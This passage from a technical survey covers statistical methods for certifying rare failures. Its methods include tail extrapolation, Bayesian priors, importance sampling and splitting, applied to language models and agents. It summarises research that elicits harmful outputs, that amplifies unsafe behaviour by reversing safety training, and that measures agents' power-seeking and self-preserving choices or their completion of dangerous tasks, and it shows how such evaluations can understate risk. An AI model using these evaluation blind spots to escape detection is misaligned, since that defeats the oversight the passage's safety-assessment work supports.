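The fault does not appear in 100,000 samples 90% of the time. When it does not appear, the observed losses have the same distribution as they would without the fault, and so do the Hill estimate, its confidence interval and any check of the power-law fit. A rule that certifies the original system 90% of the time therefore certifies the faulty one at least 81% of the time. Ruling out the fault at δ = 0.05 takes the usual three million clean samples.

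The faulty system also satisfies the second-order condition if D is large enough. With β = 1, D has to be at least 10¹², while the original system satisfies the condition however small D is. A tester who sets D at 100 has excluded the fault by assumption, and nothing in the 100,000 samples supports that choice. D plays the same role here as the moment limit M did earlier.

The extrapolation is most credible when there are reasons outside the data to think that the same mechanism produces both ordinary and extreme losses. In weather forecasting, for example, models trained only on data generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events, according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*.

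### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value extrapolation to forecast what a model will do over many more queries than its developer can test. Instead of recording only whether a single answer is harmful, it measures each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A query that produced a refusal may still have a p of one in a thousand, so an evaluation with no failures can contain evidence about how close the model came to failing.

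Their rule converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalised Pareto model with ξ = 0. The logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is then linear in ψ, with the form c − dψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to estimate the score that one query in N exceeds, which is (c + ln N)/d. Equivalently, −ln p for the riskiest of N queries falls as a power of N.

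Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻². Then −ln p is 9.2 at the first level and 4.6 at the second. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 1.15 at one in 100,000, which corresponds to a query that draws out the behaviour 32% of the time.

The main experiments used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The misuse tests covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, because a single pass through the model gives that directly. Other tests varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to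 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average forecast error in powers of ten, alongside the error of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Extrapolating the top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
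| Misaligned choices: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Of the forecasts of the highest misuse probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling up to 500 answers per query and checking each for the keyword. The average error was 0.17, and the forecasts were correct in 75% of the cases in which the highest p rose from below 0.5 in the evaluation to above 0.5 in deployment. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. This choice was correct 63% of the time, or 79% when the results differed more than a hundredfold.

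These results are useful for planning, but they don't certify an upper bound. A developer who treated the forecast as an upper bound on the highest misuse probability would have been wrong about a third of the time. Without assumptions about the tail, a valid upper bound on the one-in-N elicitation probability takes about 3N queries at δ = 0.05. Jones and colleagues used from N/10 down to fewer than N/500, and relied on the straight-line assumption in place of the missing queries.

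Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries the evaluation includes, and that the evaluation may be too small to reach the true tail. They tested their forecasts on deployments small enough to serve as evaluation sets themselves, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though real attackers adapt, and they leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

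Two groups extended the method in 2026. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

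They trace the errors to three causes. Random noise in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of input that is missing from the evaluation makes it too low, which is a practical case of the counterexample above. This may help explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high. Their misuse queries for each substance came from a single set of instructions to one model, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

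Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed. They therefore retrain the model until its tail fits the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The training needs scores from deployment-sized sets, so it saves tests only when a developer needs many forecasts of the same kind.

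In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on specific answers and keywords by estimating the probability of any harmful answer, using reweighted samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They took 309 harmful queries with 25 rewordings each and used 30% of the 7,725 texts to predict the highest risk in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was mild because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split left rewordings of practically every query on both sides. The test could not show what happens when deployment brings a new kind of query.

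### How a prior changes the number of tests

A Bayesian tester starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure probability p and updates it after the tests. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the certificate then gives an upper bound on the probability that this particular system is unsafe, given its record. For the rest of this section, δ is that bound.

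With a uniform prior the number of tests hardly changes, as Benedict's calculation showed. The prior matters much more if it includes some chance that the system never fails. Let that chance be one half, and spread the other half evenly over all values of p. After n clean tests,

P(p > α) = (1 − α)^(n+1) / (n + 2).

At n = 18 this is just under 0.05, so eighteen clean tests appear to give as much assurance as three million. This happens because the even spread puts 95% of its probability on failure rates above one in twenty, and a few clean tests refute most of those. It puts almost none on rates near one in a million, which the tester was worried about.

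### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and colleagues developed for safety-critical software, avoids this problem. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the result least favourable to the system across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

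Suppose the only stated belief is that the system is perfect with probability θ. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a failure rate just above α, where a clean record is most likely to hide it. The posterior odds that the system is unsafe are then (1 − θ)/θ × (1 − α)^n, and bringing the probability down to δ takes

n ≥ ln( (1 − θ)(1 − δ)/(θδ) ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

The table compares the two ways of filling in the rest of the prior, for α = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05.

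| Prior probability of perfection θ | Clean tests, rest spread evenly | Clean tests, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995,730 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 1,877 | 7.54 million |
| 0.1 | 170 | 5.14 million |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2.94 million |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.75 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The worst prior includes the same unsafe system that the adversary used, so the required number of tests again scales with 1/α. The assessor's stated belief θ that the system is perfect changes only the logarithmic factor. Even 90% confidence in perfection reduces the number of tests by only three quarters. Below a θ of about 0.49, the method needs more tests than the zero-failure test does, because the tests must also overcome the assessor's initial doubt.

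Weaker beliefs reduce the number of tests by less. If the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most α/10, 830,000 clean tests are needed. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the rate is at most α, no number of clean tests can raise that confidence, because the worst prior puts the rate either at α or just above it, and the tests can't distinguish the two.

Assuming that any fault would appear at least once in, say, a thousand uses does remove the factor 1/α. With θ = 0.5, the count falls to 2,943 whatever α is. But this assumption rules out rare faults, and the IBM records are evidence against it.

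An operator may care less about p than about whether the system will survive its next N uses. Littlewood notes that after a period of failure-free running, a simple Bayesian argument gives only a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. With a uniform prior on p, the probability of N more uses without failure after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), so after three million clean tests, the chance of a billion uses without failure is 0.3%.

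A prior belief that the system may be perfect helps more here. If perfection has prior probability θ = 0.5, the worst-case prior gives an 83% chance of no failures in as many further uses as there were tests (N = n). This chance falls towards 50% as N grows much larger than n, so nearly all the confidence in a long deployment comes from the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this kind for several sets of beliefs.

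### Where such beliefs could come from

Good development practice is the most common source, and Littlewood considers it a weak one. There is little evidence on how reliable the products of a given process are, and such evidence would describe only an average, while individual products vary. Supporting a θ of 0.9 with a track record would take many comparable systems, each used enough to have exposed a one-in-a-million fault.

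A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is a better reason to believe the program is perfect, at least for simple systems. Littlewood warns that the proof may contain an error, in which case we can infer nothing from it about the true failure rate, and that the specification may not capture what the engineers needed.

A falling failure rate during debugging is also limited evidence of reliability. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. Each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last, because the most common faults tend to appear first. The latest repair may also have introduced a new fault. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests passed without failure since the repair.

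Experts can combine several kinds of evidence, as they did for the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. They had records of the development process, extensive tests and an unusually large automated analysis of the code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the consensus was that the evidence supported only one in 1,000.

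## Whether choosing or reweighting the tests lowers the count

The counts so far assume that each test is an independent draw from ordinary use, but testers often have more control. In a simulator, they can choose every input, avoid repeats, and use earlier results to pick the next input. They can also test difficult conditions more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards.

### Searching for one hidden fault

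Suppose a system always responds to the same input in the same way, and the tester divides the inputs into 1/α cells that are equally likely in use. The safe system P0 never fails. Each unsafe system fails on every input in one cell and nowhere else, so its failure probability is α. (Slightly larger cells put it above the limit and hardly change the count.)

One test settles a cell, and the tester may visit the cells in any order. But until a test lands in the faulty cell, every result is a pass, so an adaptive tester follows the same path as for P0. After n tests, the tester has visited at most a fraction nα of the cells. If the adversary picks the faulty cell at random, the tester misses it with probability at least 1 − nα, and a rule that always passes P0 then issues a false certificate. A valid rule therefore needs

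n ≥ (1 − δ)/α.

Choosing the order at random doesn't avoid the bound, because it holds on average over the cells for every order the tester might draw. At least one cell is therefore missed at least that often.

With α = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 950,000 tests, compared with about three million random draws. The random draws also reach about 95% of the million cells, but about two million of them land in cells already tested. For a CVaR limit, αε/B again replaces α, so certifying ε = 0.1 with B = 1 takes 9.5 million tests instead of 30 million.

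*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) makes a similar argument about an auditor who must identify which of M policies an AI system follows. All the policies earn the same reward, and each behaves unusually in its own part of the environment. If a query can expose at most b policies, the auditor needs at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries. The −1 allows for a lucky final guess. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and b = 1, this is 949,999 queries, even if each query reveals the policy's exact action probabilities in the state queried. With b = 1,000, the bound falls to 950.

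### When choosing saves almost nothing

The reduction from 3 million tests to 950,000 depends on the fault filling a whole cell that the tester defined in advance. If ten failing inputs are instead scattered among ten million equally likely ones, the failure probability is still one in a million, but the tester needs about 2.6 million tests. The tests miss the fault only if they miss all ten failing inputs.

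In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses a random hash function to put each input into the failing set with probability α, so answers on some inputs give no information about others. Srivastava proves that n adaptively chosen queries find a failing input with probability at most nα. In this construction, the chance that none of n different inputs fails is exactly (1 − α)^n. If no single input makes up a noticeable share of use, the failing set has a total probability close to α, and the tester again needs three million tests.

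Intermittent faults have a similar effect. Shihab and colleagues show that if each test of the hidden cell provides a KL divergence of only β, the number of tests must be of order M/β. Suppose there are 100,000 cells and the faulty one fails in one run out of ten, so that the overall rate is again one in a million. Clearing each cell at δ = 0.05 then takes about 28 runs, or 2.8 million runs in total. Most language model failures are intermittent because the models' outputs are usually sampled at random.

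Larger reductions in the number of tests require knowing where failures can occur. An engineer who knows that a fault can occur only on wet floors doesn't need to test on dry ones.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses such knowledge without requiring it to be exact. The tester draws tests from a proposal distribution q in which failures are commoner than in ordinary use p. Each test x then gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

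P(failure) = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × w(x)F(x).

The average of w(x)F(x) over the tests is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, provided q can produce every failure that p can. In Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, x is an input to a model, but in most of the work described below it is one of the answers a model might give to a fixed input.

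Suppose floors are wet in one shift out of 1,000, and a robot fails in one wet shift out of 1,000 and never in a dry one. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If half the tests use wet floors, each wet test gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Ten thousand tests produce about five failures, and the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002/10,000, or one in a million. Seeing five failures in ordinary use would take about five million shifts.

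Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. Let r be the share of proposal samples that fail. Relative to the square of the true rate, the variance is

(1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ],

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is zero if every failure becomes commoner by the same factor. In that case, with r = 0.1, a standard error of 10% takes 900 samples. Ordinary sampling of a one-in-a-million failure takes 100 million.

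### What a clean reweighted sample certifies

A certificate has to allow for failures that the tester hasn't seen. Suppose the weight of every possible failure is at most W. Then q gives each failure at least 1/W times its probability in ordinary use. If the true failure probability exceeds α, a test drawn from q fails with probability above α/W, so n tests all pass with probability below (1 − α/W)^n. The clean record therefore certifies a failure probability of at most

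W(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≤ W ln(1/δ)/n.

If the tester can rule out failures on dry floors, W is 0.002 for the robot, and 5,990 clean tests are enough to certify a failure rate of one in a million at δ = 0.05. If all the tests use wet floors, W is 0.001 and 2,995 clean tests are enough.

The weights can't all be below 1, because their average over draws from q is Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. When half the tests use wet floors, a dry-floor test has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. If the robot might also fail on dry floors, W is almost 2 and the tester needs about six million clean tests, twice as many as with ordinary sampling.

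Also, only a limited share of ordinary use can have small weights. If every weight in a region is at most W, the region's probability in ordinary use is at most W times its probability under q, and therefore at most W. To cut the number of tests a thousandfold, the tester needs a separate argument that at least 99.9% of ordinary use can't produce a failure, because importance sampling moves the tests to the remaining 0.1% and provides no evidence about the rest.

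### Confident underestimates

If a proposal misses one kind of failure, its estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Suppose a system has a familiar kind of failure with probability 10⁻⁸ and an unfamiliar kind with probability 10⁻⁶. The proposal raises the familiar kind to 10% of samples and leaves the other at 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples contain about 100 familiar failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸ with a standard error of about 10%, although the true rate is 101 times the estimate.

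The estimator is still unbiased. About once in a thousand repetitions, an unfamiliar failure appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand, far above the truth. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an underestimate. The tester can't detect this from the sample, because the observed failures all have equal weights.

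Drawing half the tests from ordinary use guards against a bad proposal for the other half. No weight can then exceed 2, so a clean record is valid after twice the usual number of tests, but this again means millions of tests.

### Amplifying the failures of language models

Reweighting suits language models because a tester with access to the probabilities of a model's tokens (words or parts of words) can calculate the probability of any answer under both the original model and an altered version. Angell and colleagues make their unsafe versions by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. In one variant, the unsafe version writes only the first few tokens and the original model finishes the answer, which keeps the proposal closer to the original and the weights less variable. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match ordinary sampling with 10 to 20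 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁴.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mix a model with a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolate the trend back to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, develop this into a method that needs only one labelled batch. They studied versions of the language model Qwen3-8B further trained to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

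Their method reverses the change that the security training made. If the next token has probability p₀ before that training and p₁ after it, the amplified model gives it a probability proportional to p₀ × (p₀/p₁)^a. Setting a = −1 gives the trained model, a = 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values give models that fail increasingly often. The tester first scans unlabelled answers, 128 per setting in this example, to find a range of a over which the logarithm of the failure rate seems to be linear in a. The tester then draws and labels 1,024 answers at one setting in that range. In the example, 124 answers failed at a = 4.5.

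These failures give both the height and the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing answers, of how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with a. The token probabilities give this rate of change, so estimating the slope doesn't require a second batch. Extending the line back to a = 0 and a = −1 gives the two failure rates we want.

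Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct counts for 41 targets, some with rates of only a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Measuring rates that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. A sample of 1,024 ordinary runs with no failures certifies only that the rate is at most 0.29%.

The same 1,024 answers also give an importance-sampling estimate. Both estimates were good for short expressions, which usually have only one way to fail. The table shows some results for longer functions, as ratios of the estimate to the direct count. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

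| Coverage | Direct rate | Straight line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 94% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The first row is a real case of the confident underestimate. The reweighted figure was about 75 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The overestimate in the second row probably comes from a single rare failure with a large weight. An auditor couldn't have used coverage as a warning, because calculating it requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace.

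The straight line did better where coverage was poor, but it assumes that the slope stays the same from where failures are common to where they are rare, and in two rows it was wrong by a factor of five or more. A comparison method that used extra labelled answers to choose its proposal was more accurate on short expressions, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.36. However, it needed about four times as many labelled answers and had the same trouble with poorly covered functions.

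### Retraining a model to fail more often

Yang and colleagues test much rarer events. Their method, iterative unalignment, adjusts the model's weights until the event is common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training uses a substitute goal, such as raising the probability of a particular token throughout the answer, so it doesn't need any examples of the event. The final estimate counts only answers in which the event actually occurs.

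They applied it to 319 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were a chosen token appearing in a short text. These events are artificial, but their true probabilities are easy to calculate. The model assigns the token a probability at every step, even when it writes something else, so adding up the chances that the token first appears at each step gives an accurate reference value.

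For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Each event also required 38,400 training samples, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less compute. The gain was smaller for Gemma-2, and much smaller when three tokens had to appear in any order. For four of the five events of that kind, training used more compute than it saved.

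Yang and colleagues monitor the weights of the failures they observe, but say these weights can't certify coverage of failures that have not appeared. If the substitute goal favours one way of failing, training can make the others rarer in the proposal than they were in the original model. The rarer these other failures become, the larger their importance weights. An independent reference value can expose this problem for token events, but a developer estimating how often an agent deletes important data has no such value.

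### Tilting whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and reweight complete answers by a score φ. To favour high scores, they sample an answer y with probability proportional to e^(kφ(y)) × p(y), where p(y) is the model's own probability of y, for several values of k. They draw these samples with a Markov chain. Each step cuts the current answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. They then combine the samples from all values of k into an estimate for the original model.

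Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, tilting could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. It also revealed an unexpected failure, in which the model repeats a syllable dozens of times and still assigns the text a fairly high probability. In the far tail, however, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by almost as much as the estimates themselves, so they consider these figures probably correct only to an order of magnitude.

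The method needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches failure. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues on token events, the method accurately estimated the probabilities of fairly common events but recorded no occurrences of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Tilting provides the bound W that a certificate requires only if Z can be bounded. If a failure is an answer with a score above c, its weight is Z × e^(−kφ(y)), which is at most Z × e^(−kc). Z is the average of e^(kφ) in ordinary use, and extremely rare answers with very high scores may account for most of it. Bounding Z from samples is therefore as hard as bounding the mean of a rare, large loss.

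*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into intermediate stages using a model's internal activations. This kind of splitting gives an unbiased estimate only to the extent that a fitted distribution matches the real one.

All these methods can help a developer compare two versions of a model or decide where to look for problems. Their estimates become valid certificates only with an upper bound that also covers unseen failures. When importance sampling is part of a larger procedure, according to Ray and Thakkar, this bound must hold for a finite number of samples and, if the tester watches the results to decide when to stop, at every stopping time. Known limits on the weights make this possible. A worse proposal then widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

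### Proving part of the system safe

For some programs, a mathematical proof can supply the missing argument about where failures cannot occur. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's inputs into regions and use a solver, a tool that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout a region. Suppose the solver clears everything except a part with probability w in ordinary use. Drawing all the tests from that part gives each of them a weight of w, so the earlier formula applies with W = w:

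n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α/w)) ≈ w ln(1/δ)/α.

If w is no larger than α, no tests are needed.

| Share of use left unproved (w) | Clean tests at α = 10⁻⁶ | Clean tests at α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 billion |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2,995 |

One example in their paper is a safety monitor whose input is usually a small number. The fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use, and it depends on a condition that the solver can't analyse. One call to the solver rules out the fault in the other 99.43%. Each test in the remaining region then gives as much evidence as about 175 ordinary tests. Neither method could certify this program well alone, since the solver can't finish the proof and ordinary tests rarely reach the fault.

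The tool DiSE can be used without knowing in advance which regions the solver can handle. At each step, it either samples a region or tries to prove something about it, whichever is expected to reduce uncertainty more for the effort required. The error it reports is the sum of the sampling error, the probability of the regions it hasn't examined, and any error in the region probabilities. Each of these has a valid bound, so the total is valid too.

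One experiment tested whether a program's failure rate, 0.67%, was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs, however close the threshold was to the failure rate. When the two were within 0.05 percentage points of each other, ordinary sampling hadn't reached a decision after 200,000 runs.

The results on a public collection of test programs were more mixed. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs, which sampling can't do, but its median interval was six times wider than that of ordinary sampling. The 126 programs were those left from an initial 601. Of the others, 158 used features the tool doesn't support, such as pointers, and 147 exceeded the time limit.

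The table's counts for α = 10⁻⁹ are calculated, and Ray and Thakkar did not test a program against that limit. The calculation also assumes the tester knows the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. If the tester believes the unproved region accounts for 0.1% of use but it actually accounts for 1%, a certificate for one failure in a million supports a limit of only one in 100,000.

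## Whether a rare failure can be certified step by step or part by part

Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong, each far more common than the accident itself. If a failure requires three events that each happen once in a hundred uses, and their probabilities can be multiplied, the failure happens once in a million uses. A tester could then study each event separately, because a few hundred tests can detect events that common.

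### What multiplication saves

Suppose a failure requires three steps in order, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the tester can start a test at any step. To certify that the product is at most 10⁻⁶, the tester runs n tests at each step and issues the certificate only if none of the steps ever occurs. The record is clean with probability

((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))^n.

Among systems whose three step failure probabilities multiply to just above 10⁻⁶, the probability that every test is clean is highest when each step fails with probability 0.01. The rule is therefore valid at δ = 0.05 if 0.99^(3n) is at most 0.05, which takes n = 100 tests per step. This is 300 clean tests in total, compared with 2,995,731 for testing the whole failure directly.

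A hundred clean tests of a single step show only that its probability is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence, and multiplying three such limits gives 26 in a million. The joint calculation gives a lower limit because the product is that large only if all three steps are at their limits together, and the chance of 300 clean tests would then be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000.

With k steps, the total number of clean tests is at least

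ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α^(1/k))) ≈ ln(1/δ)/α^(1/k).

Choosing the steps adaptively can't lower this bound, because the adversary can give every step the same probability, α^(1/k). Each test is then equally likely to show no failure, whichever step it covers. The table uses δ = 0.05 and rounds the total up so that every step gets the same number of tests.

| Steps the failure needs | Tests at α = 10⁻⁶ | Tests at α = 10⁻⁹ |
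|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995,731 | 2,995,732,273 |
| 2 | 2,996 | 94,732 |
| 3 | 300 | 2,997 |
| 4 | 96 | 532 |
| 6 | 30 | 96 |

### When the system can try again

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study this idea for AI agents that might complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. The task consists of k milestones, and evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Success is the bad outcome here, so a clean record is one in which the agent never succeeds. In deployment the agent may make many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, so they ask how likely it is to finish the task within m attempts.

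The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. This run can end at any attempt from the kth to the mth, so the chance of completion is at most

(m − k + 1) × p₁p₂…p_k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the m attempts. The factor in front is then C(m, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m.

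When completion is rare and m is large, the minimum number of clean tests is approximately

- ln(1/δ) × (m/α)^(1/k) under full reset
- ln(1/δ) × m/(k! × α)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress

where α is now the limit on the chance of completing the task within m attempts. With four milestones, a million attempts, α = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.025, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that about 1,200 clean tests are enough under full reset, but that an agent that keeps its progress needs about 16 million. Such an agent can fail hundreds of thousands of times at one milestone and lose nothing, so the tests have to show that each milestone is nearly impossible by itself, with a success rate of around one in 4.5 million. Testing whole campaigns would still cost more, since it would take about 37,000 clean campaigns of up to a million attempts each.

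Many real tasks fall between these cases, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. Suppose one checkpoint segment has three milestones and another has one. As m grows, the agent becomes almost certain to get through the short segment at some point, so testing that segment is no longer useful. The required number of tests then grows as m^(1/3) instead of m^(1/2). In the limit, an evaluator using the fewest tests must divide them equally among the milestones of the segments that are still hard to finish and run almost none elsewhere.

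These counts come from applying the clean-record argument for a single failure probability to every unsafe combination of milestone probabilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the best fixed division of tests needs at most k more tests than the minimum for any rule, including adaptive ones.

They apply the theory to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. With a 1% limit on the probability of completion and δ = 0.025, each model's forty failed runs are enough to certify 169 attempts under full reset by the formula above, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the same runs certify only 10 attempts, because the worst case has a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, and the chance of at least four successes in eleven attempts is then above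 1%.

### What the clean tests leave unchecked

The multiplication requires that, after any history in deployment, the agent's chance of success on its next attempt is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the tests don't check it.

It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. In one counterexample, a hidden factor is present in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds if it is present and fails if it is absent. An agent tested on either of two milestones from a fresh start succeeds with probability r, so multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate of r² for completing both. The true probability is r, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. With r = 0.001, the estimate is one in a million, while the true probability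 is one in a thousand.

The same hidden factor removes the saving in the three-step example. If one cause can produce all three steps, 300 clean tests show only that its probability is at most about 1%, the same limit that 300 clean tests of the whole system would give. Lowering that limit to one in a million again takes three million tests, however the tester divides them among the steps.

For an AI agent, the hidden factor might be an unusual prompt or a piece of knowledge that helps at every milestone. The agent might also learn from its failed attempts, or find a route that skips a milestone. Højmark and colleagues, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

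### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces the prepared states with states that real runs have reached. The tester starts many ordinary runs, keeps those that pass the first stage, copies each of them several times, and lets the copies continue independently. With two stages, the estimate uses the identity

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1),

which holds however strongly the stages depend on each other.

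Suppose 1% of runs pass the first stage and one in 10,000 of these then fails. Ten thousand runs produce about 100 survivors, and continuing each survivor 1,000 times produces about ten failures. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to produce ten failures. Splitting also gives the right answer in the hidden-factor example, because every survivor of the first stage carries the hidden factor with it.

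The survivors can still miss a rare kind of run. Suppose one run in 100,000 passes the first stage for an unusual reason that also makes failure certain. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million, but about 90% of the time the 10,000 starting runs include none of these, and the estimate comes out near one in a million. The estimator is unbiased but usually too low, like importance sampling with a proposal that misses one kind of failure. If something decided at the start of a run can make failure certain, showing that it happens in fewer than one in a million runs takes three million starting runs, no matter how many copies are made of the survivors.

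Language models suit splitting because they write one token at a time, so a tester can stop and copy a partial answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep a fixed number of partial answers and pause at regular checkpoints to sort them into groups by how close they seem to the rare event. They copy answers in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The adjustment keeps the estimate unbiased even if the grouping is useless, but a poor grouping makes it noisier.

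In one experiment, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a highly toxic continuation. It occurred only 13 times in about a million ordinary samples, for an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues ran each version of their method 40 times with 14,336 samples. Efficiency here is the number of ordinary samples needed for the same variance, divided by the number of samples used.

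| How the method sorted partial answers | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations early, toxicity score later | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
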